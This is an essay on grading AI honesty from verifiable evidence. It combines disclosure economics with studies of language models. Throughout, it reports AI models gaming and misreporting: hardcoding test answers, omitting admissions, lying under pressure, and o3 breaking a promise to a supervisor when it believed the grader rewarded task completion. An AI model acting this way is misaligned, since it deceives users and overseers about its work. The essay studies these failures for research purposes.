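# When honesty is graded: whether checking evidence leads to disclosure or to silence

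## What it means to grade honesty

Grading honesty means rewarding a party for telling the truth about what it knows or has done. Auditors do something similar with companies, and tax inspectors with taxpayers. AI developers now do it with language models, which report on their own work to users. Graders can seldom see what the other party believes, so they reward claims that the evidence supports. This lets the other party choose which true things to say. According to one argument from economics, it will disclose everything it can show, because the grader will take silence as a sign of bad news. A contrary conjecture is that it will disclose only what is easiest to check.

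Suppose a user asks a coding model, a language model that writes and edits software, to add file uploads to a web application. The model finishes the job and writes a short report, which could include four things. It ran the project's forty tests, and all of them passed. It never tried a file larger than one megabyte. It judges that an attacker could not use the new feature to take over the server, though it cannot prove this. And one of the forty tests passed only because the model had hardcoded the expected answer, meaning that it wrote the answer straight into the program. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoded test cases and downplayed issues among the things that current AIs routinely do to score well.

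The coding model is the *sender*, the party that holds the information and chooses what to say. The *grader* is the person or program that rewards the sender based on what it says and what can be checked. The statement about the forty tests is a *verifiable claim* because the grader can confirm it from evidence that the sender shows or points to, here the log of the test run. An admission of the shortcut is also verifiable once the model points to the line of code, and so is the gap in the testing if the grader has a record of everything the model ran. The security judgement is an *unprovable assertion*. The model may have good grounds for it and may well be right, but nothing it could attach to the report would settle the matter, since a log of ten failed attacks doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

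*Silence* is saying nothing on a matter, and it takes three forms. The model can withhold a finding, such as the hardcoded answer it knows about. It can omit a claim that it would be willing to defend, such as the security judgement, because it gains nothing by making the claim. The third form is *abstention*, in which the user asks a direct question, such as whether the feature is secure, and the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. An abstention is visible, but a grader will notice a withheld finding or an omitted claim only if it already has some idea of what the report should contain.

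### Honesty and accuracy

A statement is honest if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. If the coding model believes that the upload feature is secure and says so, but is mistaken, its statement is honest but inaccurate. If it suspects a hole and assures the user that there is none, it has lied, even if the feature turns out to have no hole.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) responds to the complaint that AI developers have often measured accuracy and called it honesty. It tests the two separately, using 1,500 examples that each concern a factual proposition, such as a country's poverty rate in a given year. Ren and colleagues first ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers agree, they are taken as the model's belief. The researchers then put the same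 model under pressure in a scenario such as drafting a press statement where a false figure would be convenient. A language model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares these positions. The benchmark counts a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. These automated verdicts agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of a validation sample of 150.

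Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). All of these models are now old, so the scores are little evidence about current ones, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty is still useful.

The most relevant feature of MASK for this report is that it does not count silence as lying. Ren and colleagues deliberately limited the test to explicit falsehoods and left out deception by omission. Their honesty score is one minus the proportion of examples in which the model lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, the lowest rate in the main list, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of that score must have come from evasions, refusals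 and cases where the model had no consistent belief. Readers can separate these cases from openly stated beliefs because Ren and colleagues publish the breakdown, but a training process that received only the score could not.

Grading honesty from evidence is also difficult because evidence helps establish whether a claim is true, while honesty depends on whether the sender believes it. If a model sincerely calls code secure and someone later breaks in, the grader will mark the model down. It will also pass a model that hid its doubts about the code, as long as nobody breaks in. The grader directly rewards true statements it can confirm, so it rewards honesty only to the extent that honest senders make more of these statements than dishonest ones.

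### Two kinds of grader

Much of the disagreement turns on what the grader does when the sender says nothing.

A *fixed-rule grader* gives silence the same score no matter who stays silent. One simple rule would award a point for each claim that checks out, deduct a point for each claim that fails, and give zero for anything left unsaid. MASK's honesty score also follows a fixed rule, which gives silence full marks. Under the simple rule, the coding model's claim about the forty tests would earn a point. Its security judgement would earn nothing, since no one can confirm it, and might lose a point if someone finds a hole. The score for admitting the shortcut would depend on whether the rule treats the admission as a confirmed claim or as a confession of bad work. Some developers avoid this problem by asking for a *confession* in a stricter sense, a separate report that they reward only for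 honesty.

An *inferring grader* draws a conclusion from silence by considering who would have stayed silent. Suppose that a hundred coding models have done the upload task and fifty of them took a shortcut. Each can attach a complete record of its edits, which would show whether it took one. Forty-five of the fifty clean models attach the record, but the other five don't, and neither do any of the models that took a shortcut. Fifty of the fifty-five reports without a record therefore come from models that took a shortcut. When the grader finds no record, it should raise its estimate of the chance of a shortcut from 50% to 50/55, or about 91%. This gives the five clean models that stayed silent a reason to attach their records as well, which is the first step in what economists call *unraveling*. A fixed-rule grader that gave zero for a missing record would not have put this pressure on them.

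If all fifty clean models attach their records, and the grader treats a missing record as a sure sign of a shortcut, the situation is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour while the other keeps to its own. A clean model that stopped attaching its record would look as if it had taken a shortcut. A model that did take a shortcut gains nothing by attaching its record, which would only confirm what the grader already assumes. The grader has no reason to be more lenient, because its assumption is correct. With a fixed-rule grader, only the sender adjusts, and the question is which report scores best under the rule.

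Actual graders do not always belong clearly to one side. A script that runs tests is about as fixed as a rule can be, while an experienced code reviewer who finds no mention of large files will probably wonder why. A *judge model*, a language model that developers use to grade another model's output, is harder to classify. It behaves much like a fixed rule when given a checklist with points for each item. But if it is asked how far the user should trust the report, it might treat an omission as the reviewer would, provided it detects the omission.

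### Training in place of strategy

The economic arguments depend on the sender thinking ahead about what the grader will conclude. It is far from obvious that a language model does this, but training can produce much the same behaviour even if it doesn't.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be very simple for programming tasks. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, which covers the making of an open language model, describes how the model writes a program, the developers run test cases on it to produce a reward, and the algorithm reinforces the pieces of text that earned large rewards and discourages those that earned small ones. When no test can settle the question, such as how candid a written report is, a judge model can supply the score.

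Now suppose that the coding model at first admits its shortcuts in 99 reports out of 100, and that the judge model scores the one report without the admission a little higher. In a simplified picture of training, each round multiplies the odds of leaving the admission out by a constant, say 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 99. After twelve rounds the model leaves the admission out more often than not, and after twenty it does so in about 97% of reports. This happens without the model ever forming a plan to conceal anything. If the judge model had scored reports with the admission higher, the same process would have driven omissions towards zero. Real training is noisier, and researchers are only starting to measure it properly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common.

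This kind of selection is an imperfect substitute for strategy. It can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, while a strategic sender could think of a new kind of report. It also fits the model to the grader used in training. Unlike a strategic sender, a model trained this way would not change its reports on learning that the grader had changed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether trained models change in this way. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented memos, articles and papers about what various parties want. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs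 while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty; the other version swaps the two. They then gave the model a coding task that it could not complete without a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the course of training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the same pattern on a task that tempts the model to falsify regulatory logs. It also reports that on trivial matters of coding style, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew on average over 14 evaluations, although the evidence was mixed on some.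 The balance between parties other than the grader moved comparatively little.

This is good evidence that one model came to follow its grader, but weaker evidence about models in general, because it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. In a first attempt to repeat the result on another model, the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Models may differ in this respect. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail over habits that score well without it, but neither experiment tests that idea. The Olmo result is also compatible with training selecting for behaviour that scores well, since such behaviour can spread through a model that has no notion of a grader.

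The 9% is as interesting as the 87% for grading honesty. A model that follows its grader will keep its promises while it believes that the grader rewards honesty, and it will present as honesty whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and falsified reports, but not what the model left out.

### The conjecture

The conjecture is that grading honesty on verified evidence leaves only the most easily checked claims. It has no settled name or recognised author, but one can put it together from known results in economics and machine learning. It contains two assertions that should be considered separately.

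One is that behaviour moves to an extreme. A small but steady difference in score compounds, as it did over the twenty rounds above, until a given kind of statement appears in nearly every report or in almost none. The other is that the statements that remain are those with the lowest *verification cost*, meaning what the sender loses by making a claim checkable and having it checked, including the effort of producing evidence and the risk that the check will turn up something unwelcome. The coding model's report would shrink to one line saying that all forty tests passed, with the log attached. The line is true and anyone can confirm it in seconds, but it is misleading because it leaves out that one of the forty passes doesn't show the code works, and it doesn't mention large files or security.

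Either assertion could be wrong even if the other is right. If the grader draws inferences from missing evidence, and treats a missing edit record as it did among the hundred models, reports may well run to an extreme, with senders disclosing everything they can prove. If producing the record takes a lot of work, some clean models may include it while others don't, and behaviour may settle somewhere in between. The security judgement is a problem in every case, because even a grader that draws such inferences learns nothing from a missing proof if no sender could have supplied it.

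## The view that grading leads to full disclosure

The argument for full disclosure began as a response to Akerlof (1970), who described a used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers in this market cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of the better cars find this price too low and keep their cars. Average quality and the price then fall, and the owners of the next-best cars leave as well. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, pointed out that owners dissatisfied with the average price can get a certificate of quality instead of leaving. Using examples from the labour market, he argued that certification "unravels from the top down", with the best certifying first. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit him with the first use of the term.

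Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) turned this into a general theorem about a single seller who knows more than the buyer.

### Five qualities

Suppose a sender's work has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The sender knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants the highest possible grade. The grader wants the grade to match the quality.

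If every sender stays silent, the grader's best guess about a silent sender is the average, 3. A sender with a 5 can gain two points by disclosing, and a sender with a 4 can gain one. Once they disclose, only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 remain silent and the average falls to 2, so a sender with a 3 now gains a point by disclosing. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 discloses to gain half a point. The grader can then infer that any silent sender has a 1, and a sender with a 1 gets the same grade whether or not it discloses.

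These rounds are steps of reasoning, and a sender and grader who both understand them can go straight to the end. If senders of different qualities are silent, the best of them is above the group's average and wants to disclose. So a silent group can be stable only if all its senders have the same quality, and that quality has to be the lowest, since if only the 3s were silent, the 1s and 2s would join them. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses the same five values in a laboratory game and notes that this outcome is the game's only equilibrium.

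Real senders can also say something true but vague, which Grossman illustrates with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers always assume the worst quality that fits the statement, so the seller can do no better than state the true number. A grader reasoning this way about the coding model's report would take "works with files up to one megabyte" to mean that the model had tried nothing larger.

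In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, much as the coding model knows several facts about its work. He earns a commission on the quantity he sells, and his reports may be vague but never false. Milgrom's proof also works for the five qualities. Each sender can get a grade at least as high as its quality by proving that quality. The grader's beliefs are right on average, so the grades must average 3, the same as the qualities. If one sender got a grade above its quality, another would have to get one below, and that sender would prove its quality instead. Every sender therefore gets a grade equal to its quality, whatever mixture of precise and vague statements it could have used. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism".

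### What each assumption does

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and call several of them strong. The most important ones support different steps in the argument.

Senders with a 5 can leave the silent group only if nobody can fake a 5. If a sender with a 1 could make the same claim without risk, the grader would learn nothing from it. Grossman uses guarantees to keep sellers truthful. A diamond seller can promise a refund if the stone weighs less than he says, and buyers treat a statement without such a promise as if he had said nothing.

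Free proof matters most at the end of the chain, because the gain from disclosing shrinks from two points for a 5 to half a point for a 2. If proof lowered the sender's payoff by 0.6 of a point, the 2s would stay silent. Grossman says the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. The grader also has to know that the sender has the evidence, since otherwise a sender with bad news could pass for one with no evidence. Milgrom assumes this in an extreme form, in which the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

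The value of silence falls from one round to the next because the grader is sceptical. If the grader still valued silence at 3 after the 4s and 5s had disclosed, the process would stop there, and the 1s and 2s would benefit. The grader doesn't need any experience with the sender to be sceptical. Grossman deliberately considers buyers who have never dealt with the seller and never will again. These buyers only have to work out which sellers would profit from saying nothing.

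Full disclosure does require the grader to respond to evidence. Milgrom's game also has a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, even an unexpected one. It is less clear what would exclude this outcome in training. If a judge model gives no credit for admissions and evidence, the coding model will seldom offer any, and the developers will have few examples that could reveal the problem.

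Finally, every sender has to want a higher grade, and a better impression always has to earn one. With a pass mark, the second condition fails. Suppose the grader passes any sender whose expected quality is above 2.5. If all five stay silent, the average is 3 and they all pass, so a sender with a 5 gains nothing by proving it. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, make the same point about a buyer who can only buy or not buy. Good senders may not mind being mistaken for worse ones as long as the buyer buys. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in such cases, but not the only one. This is a serious limitation for AI, because many programming tasks are graded simply as right or wrong.

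Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one he has heard. He isn't misled, but he doesn't learn how bad the unreported facts are. This differs from the selective reporting in the conjecture, because all of Milgrom's facts are equally easy to check and the salesman chooses which to report by how favourable they are.

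### Rival senders

Extreme scepticism requires the grader to know what the sender could have shown and what the sender wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between senders could make up for a lack of this knowledge. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed grader may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed one. If the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even eliminate the grader's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full revelation requires that some sender want the truth known, whatever it is.

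The example with five qualities shows why opposing interests matter. Suppose a naive grader always gives silence a 3, and a critic has the same evidence as the sender but wants a low grade. If the quality is 4 or 5, the sender will prove it. If it is 1 or 2, the critic will. If it is 3, neither gains by speaking, and the grader's guess is already right. The grader therefore always gives the correct grade without inferring anything from silence. A second sender who also wanted a high grade would not help, because both senders would stay silent when the quality was 1 or 2.

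For the coding model, the critic could be a second model that the developer rewards for finding faults, including the hardcoded answer, provided that it could see the code. Having two coding models compete for the same job is less promising. Among sellers, at least, competition can encourage silence. Dranove and Jin describe work by the economist Board in which two rival firms may both conceal their quality, even though disclosure is free, because letting buyers compare them would force them to compete harder on price.

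### Senders who gain nothing from proof

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the best sender in a silent group gains by disclosing. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies settings in which no sender gains from revealing everything. In its main example, the sender is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. She wants the monopolist to think she values it little.

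Suppose the buyer values the product at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and the product costs the seller nothing. If she stays silent, the seller does best by charging 3, which she will pay three times out of five. A buyer with a value of 5 then gains 2, whereas she would gain nothing by revealing her value. A buyer with a value of 1 won't buy at that price, but proving her value would not help her, because the seller would then charge 1 and take the whole benefit of the sale. So silence is stable. Full disclosure is also stable, because if the seller takes silence as a sign of a 5 and charges 5, no buyer gains by staying silent.

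Ali and colleagues prove that outcomes in such settings can range from full disclosure, through many kinds of partial disclosure, to none. They compare these settings with one in which the sender can commit to a disclosure policy before learning her own type. Under their assumptions, for any pair of average payoffs that such a policy could give the two sides, some equilibrium without commitment comes arbitrarily close to it. They apply the result to insurance, where a customer can show her medical records, and to bargaining with someone who can veto a policy. Allowing insurance customers to disclose can leave them better or worse off than banning disclosure, depending on which equilibrium occurs.

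An AI developer might be in this position if it could prove that meeting a safety standard costs it little, and the regulator then tightened the standard until the saving was gone. The result matters less for a coding model that trains on one report at a time, because no later loss offsets a better grade.

### The case for AI

The view looks most convincing for evidence like the coding model's record of edits. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can store every command, so the grader knows that the record exists. The model can't fake the record if it has no way to alter it. Checking is also easy, since a program can rerun the forty tests or look up the line of code that the model points to. Several assumptions that are doubtful for shops and restaurants could therefore hold for AI systems because the developer has made them hold. The report is still useful to a grader with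 the complete record, because records are long and it is much easier to check a shortcut that the model has pointed out than to find one.

Grossman remarks that if only a few specific pieces of information matter, a buyer will simply ask the seller for them. A grader could likewise ask the coding model whether it hardcoded any expected answers. If it had, it could no longer leave this out unnoticed. It would have to admit it, deny it despite the record, or decline to answer, and a sceptical grader would have little trouble interpreting a refusal.

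Developers might be able to build in the scepticism too. They could tell a judge model to assume the worst that is consistent with the report, as Grossman's buyers do. Or they could regularly compare the judge's scores for silent reports with the true quality of the work, and correct the scores. As the coding model began attaching evidence to its better work, the score for silence would fall, and training might take the model through the same rounds as in the five-quality example. The scores would also have to be fine enough to reward each improvement, and the model would have to disclose sometimes already, so that training had something to reinforce.

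### Claims that no one can prove

The theorem covers only evidence that exists and that the sender can show, so it does not apply to the coding model's security judgement. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who may know that he is the best in existence but has no affordable way to prove it to a patient. If no seller can prove anything, good and bad sellers get the same price, which is the problem Akerlof described.

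Grossman points out that a seller who can't prove a car is well made can still offer a warranty, because a breakdown is easy to verify. He shows that when buyers dislike risk and can't affect the chance of a breakdown, a single seller will offer a full warranty whatever the quality of the product. Buyers refuse anything less, since only a seller who expected to profit at their expense would offer it. But because good and bad sellers offer the same warranty, buyers are protected without learning whether the product is good. Similarly, a promise to compensate the user for any break-in would make the coding model's security judgement safer to rely on, but the user couldn't tell from the promise whether the upload feature was secure.

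Grossman concedes that asking also has limits, since a buyer may not know what to ask about. A house, for example, could have any of a great many defects. A law requiring sellers to disclose every important defect they know of could help, but Grossman warns that sellers who fear lawsuits may disclose so much irrelevant information that buyers can no longer judge quality from it. A grader that punished every omission could lead a coding model to do the same.

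The theorem also treats the sender's knowledge as fixed. The coding model never tried a large file, so it has no result to disclose. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that when information is costly to acquire, a duty to disclose it can lead sellers to collect less. They suggest that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects for this reason. A coding model that had to report every failed test could likewise run fewer tests.

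## The view that costs and missing evidence allow silence

The argument for full disclosure assumes that providing evidence costs the sender nothing and that the grader knows the sender has evidence. If either assumption fails, some senders gain by staying silent, even when the grader draws every inference it can. The grader still treats silence as a bad sign, but not as proof of the worst.

The arithmetic is easiest if quality can be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average is then 0.5, and a tenth of senders have a quality below 0.1. The sender and the grader each want what they wanted in the example with five qualities.

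### When proof has a cost

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by the accounting researcher Verrecchia study senders who bear a cost when they disclose. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a 2001 survey of later work, Verrecchia considers the most compelling cost to be revealing something competitors can use. For the coding model, the cost might be the time needed to produce evidence or the points lost for a longer report.

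Suppose the cost is 0.1. If every sender stays silent, each earns 0.5, so senders with a quality above 0.6 do better by disclosing. Once they disclose, the rest average 0.3, and anyone above 0.4 does better by disclosing. The average of the silent group then falls to 0.2, and senders above 0.3 disclose too. The threshold keeps falling in smaller steps, to 0.25, 0.225 and so on, but it never falls below 0.2. At that limit, a silent sender earns 0.1, the average quality of senders between 0 and 0.2. The best of them would also end up with 0.1 by disclosing, after the cost.

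The same reasoning works for any cost. Let c be the cost and T the *disclosure threshold*, the quality above which a sender prefers to disclose. Silent senders have qualities between 0 and T, so they average T/2. A sender at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth of senders stay silent, and at 0.25, half do. At 0.5 nobody discloses, because even a perfect sender would get only 0.5 after the cost, the same as from staying silent when everyone else does.

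The grader is right about the silent group on average, but it can't distinguish between its members. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a sender with a quality of 0.18 gets the same grade as one with a quality of 0.02. The better sender could prove its quality, but it would gain only 0.08, which is less than the cost.

The average grade is 0.5 however much senders disclose, so the cost of disclosing is a pure loss for senders as a group. When that cost is 0.1, four fifths of them disclose. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes, that a company in this position would prefer to commit itself never to disclose. Jovanovic went further and concluded that the market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. He warned that this conclusion might depend on special features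 of his model, in particular the assumption that sellers cannot lie. The conclusion is also a poor guide to AI training, because a developer who learns about the hardcoded answer can fix the software and improve the next model, and the calculation leaves out that benefit.

A given cost keeps a smaller share of senders silent when quality varies more. If quality ran from 0 to 2, a cost of 0.1 would still silence only senders below 0.2, but they would now be a tenth of the total. Verrecchia finds the same tendency in his worked example, at least when costs are not trivial. But he notes that other researchers have built equally sensible models with the opposite prediction, and he calls the relation between assumptions and predictions fragile.

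### When the sender may have nothing to show

Cost can't explain why company managers withhold facts that would be free to reveal, such as their own forecast of the year's earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, suggests one explanation, which is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) develop this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Suppose crashes sometimes destroy the coding model's test log. A model whose log shows failures can then say nothing and pass for one whose log is gone, but only if a model that really has lost its log can't prove it.

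In a group of 100 senders whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, 25 have no evidence and 75 have evidence they can disclose for free. If the informed senders with quality below 1/3 stay silent, the silent group contains 25 of them, who average 1/6, and the 25 without evidence, who average 1/2. Silence is then worth 1/3, the average of the whole silent group. Informed senders above that value prefer to disclose and those below it prefer silence, so nobody wants to switch.

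In general, let q be the share of senders without evidence. Disclosure is free, so the threshold T equals the value of silence. The silent group consists of a share q with an average of 1/2 and a share (1 − q)T with an average of T/2. Setting the average of the whole group equal to T gives

q/2 + (1 − q)T²/2 = T × [q + (1 − q)T].

This simplifies to q(1 − T)² = T². Taking square roots gives T = √q/(1 + √q), which is 1/3 when q is 0.25.

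Because of the square root, even a small amount of missing evidence lets a disproportionate number of informed senders stay silent. If one sender in a hundred has no evidence, the threshold is 1/11, and nine of the 99 informed senders stay silent too. The threshold approaches 0.5 as q approaches 1 but never reaches it, so missing evidence can protect only below-average senders, whereas a high enough cost silences even the best. Senders who have no evidence are worse off as a result. With q at 0.25, they receive 1/3 instead of the 1/2 they would get if they could prove they had none.

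News from another source can reveal that a sender was hiding evidence. Suppose a sender with a quality of 0.25 has stayed silent because the grader valued silence at 1/3, and the grader then learns from another source that the quality is below 0.4. Repeating the calculation on the shorter range gives silence a value of about 0.13. The sender now does better by proving 0.25, but this also shows that it had evidence. Kwon describes this pattern in companies, where managers who respond to bad news by revealing that things are less bad than investors feared had probably been withholding information.

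Smith suggests that the two explanations suit different settings. When companies black out parts of the contracts they file with regulators, no one doubts that they know what the contracts say, so the likely reason is the cost of disclosure. But outsiders can't predict when a drug company will get its trial results, so an investor who hears nothing may reasonably assume that the company doesn't have them yet.

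### One model for both

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat disclosure costs and missing evidence as cases of a single problem. Each sender in their model has a private cost of disclosure, and the grader knows only the range of possible costs. If the cost is the same for everyone, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero for some senders and infinite for others, the result is Dye's, since an infinite cost prevents disclosure just as a lack of evidence does. A sender discloses when its quality minus its cost is at least the value of silence, which is the average quality of senders who don't disclose.

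The two problems reinforce each other. In the running example, a cost of 0.1 alone puts the threshold at 0.2, and missing evidence for a quarter of senders alone puts it at 0.33. With both, the threshold for informed senders is about 0.44, because they can earn 0.34 by staying silent and also save the cost.

Cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, though. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if no sender's cost exceeds its quality, where the worst quality is zero. In this equilibrium, the grader gives silence a zero, so every sender does at least as well by proving its quality. A fixed cost of 0.1 breaks the condition because it exceeds the whole grade of any sender with quality below 0.1. But if better work takes more proving, so that the cost is always 60% of the quality, each sender keeps 40% of its quality after the cost, which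 is at least as good as the zero it would get for silence.

But complete silence is also an equilibrium in the same example. If nobody discloses, silence is worth 0.5, and even a perfect sender would keep only 0.4 by proving itself. Akerlof's used-car market has the same structure, where keeping the car corresponds to disclosing and selling it at the going price corresponds to silence. Bertomeu and colleagues also give an example with a fixed cost and two groups of companies, one weaker and one stronger, which has three equilibria. In the first, silence is worth little because mostly weak companies are silent. In the second, many companies from the stronger group are silent too, and silence is worth about twice as much. The third lies between these, and in it, oddly, a higher cost leads to more disclosure.

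To choose between equilibria, they use a test that the economist Farrell devised in 1993 for messages nobody can verify. In the 60% example, if everyone is disclosing, one sender could propose that the grader treat a silent sender as average. Every sender would be better off with the average of 0.5 than with 40% of its own quality, so all of them would make the same proposal, and the grader would be correct to accept it. Full disclosure therefore fails the test. In general, only the equilibrium with the least disclosure can pass, so full disclosure can pass only when it is the only equilibrium.

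How much this matters for AI depends on whether the grader is open to such proposals. A developer can build scepticism about silence into a judge model and leave it there, whereas no one in a market can set what buyers believe about silence. If every report to the judge then includes the evidence, nothing will show the scepticism to be mistaken.

Bertomeu and colleagues also have a result that they call an "admittedly shocking contradiction" of Verrecchia and Dye. Suppose a sender can publicly spend less than the full cost of proof, even though this verifies nothing. The grader then ends up knowing every sender's quality. If proof costs a fixed 0.1, senders with a quality above 0.1 pay for it. A sender with a quality of 0.06 spends 0.06, and the grader takes the amount spent as the quality. This leaves the sender with zero, whereas paying for proof would leave it with −0.04. It can't gain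 by spending 0.09 to look better, because the higher grade would only repay the extra expense.

The same device also stops informed senders from hiding among those without evidence. Senders without evidence each throw away 0.5, the average quality, and the grader gives them 0.5 in return. Informed senders below 0.5 would be left with nothing if they imitated them, and silence now earns zero, so every informed sender discloses. But the senders without evidence are also left with nothing, whereas with q at 0.25 they would have kept 1/3 under partial silence. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves doubt that senders would settle on such a wasteful arrangement. A coding model could do so only if the grader gave it a way to throw away points publicly.

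Whether a cost can sustain silence also depends on how bad outcomes are distributed. The threshold of 2c comes from a case where quality has a worst possible value and disasters are not unusually common. Bertomeu and colleagues consider a distribution with no lower limit, in which extremely bad outcomes are fairly common. Wherever the threshold falls in their case, the silent group's average is at least one unit below its best member. If disclosure costs less than one unit, that member always gains by disclosing, so no silent group is stable. For the coding model, this suggests that a modest cost is a weaker excuse for silence about a possible catastrophe, such as deleting a user's files, than about slightly clumsy code.

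Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could issue a forecast of their earnings. With a single fixed threshold, no company would disclose news below it, but companies often forecast bad results. The fitted equation implies that a company issues a forecast about 34% of the time when its earnings turn out to match analysts' expectations, 38% when they are one standard deviation better, and 30% when they are one standard deviation worse. The model can explain such a weak connection only if costs vary widely. Their estimated average is 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of 4.0.

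Under the assumed bell-shaped distribution, about a third of these costs are negative, meaning that the company gets some other benefit from disclosing. Smith mentions two possible benefits, a reputation for being forthcoming and protection from lawsuits. "Cost" therefore covers every unobserved reason to disclose or stay silent. The estimates are good evidence against a single threshold, but they can't be used to tell which reasons companies had.

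### Pass marks

As noted earlier, a pass mark can stop unraveling even when proof is free and everyone has it. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work out which sellers can hide among better ones. In the simplest version of their example, a buyer will buy only if she expects the quality to be at least 0.75. Every seller with a quality of 0.5 or more says only that the quality is at least 0.5. The average quality of these sellers is 0.75, so she buys from all of them. Sellers above 0.75 gain nothing by being more precise, and sellers below 0.5 can't truthfully say this.

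Half of all sellers make a sale in this way. In another equilibrium, all of them reveal their quality and only the top quarter sell. The buyer in the first equilibrium would therefore have refused half of her purchases if she had known the quality. If the sellers said nothing at all, the average quality would be 0.5 and she would buy nothing, so they need a statement that excludes the worst cases and is vague about the rest.

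"All forty tests passed" could be such a statement. It rules out code that doesn't run, but it is true of both sound code and code with a hardcoded answer. If the code behind such reports is good enough on average for the grader to approve it, a model with sound code has no reason to attach its record of edits, and a model that took a shortcut is also approved.

Giving the buyer a third response can let some sellers do better than others with higher quality. Suppose she can also choose a basic version of the product, which she wants if she expects a quality between 0.5 and 0.75, and which earns the seller half as much as the full version. In the equilibrium that is best for sellers, those with quality above about 0.69 make the same statement as those between 0.25 and about 0.31. The group's average quality is 0.75, so she buys the full version from all of them. Sellers in the middle sell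 only the basic version, because the shared statement would be false for them and proving their exact quality would not get them a better sale. Milgrom showed that sellers can no longer hide their quality this way if the buyer can adjust the quantity she buys in arbitrarily small steps.

Sellers who can choose how to be tested may prefer coarse results. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study a seller who doesn't yet know the quality of an asset and can pay for a test. They conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose the test, and that a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass.

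### Choosing not to test

A sender can avoid bad news by not looking for it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a duty to disclose can encourage sellers not to test, and that without one sellers will test and disclose.

The reason is how buyers interpret silence. Suppose testing is free and no law requires disclosure. If sellers never tested, buyers would value their products at 0.5. Any seller could then test in secret, disclose a result above 0.5 and withhold a worse one. Buyers expect this, so they take silence as a sign of a bad result, and the usual unraveling leads sellers to test and disclose everything. If the law instead requires sellers to disclose any result they have, and they obey it, silence can only mean that the seller did not test, so buyers value the product at 0.5. A test would also earn the seller 0.5 on average, so even a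 slight expense or a dislike of risk deters testing.

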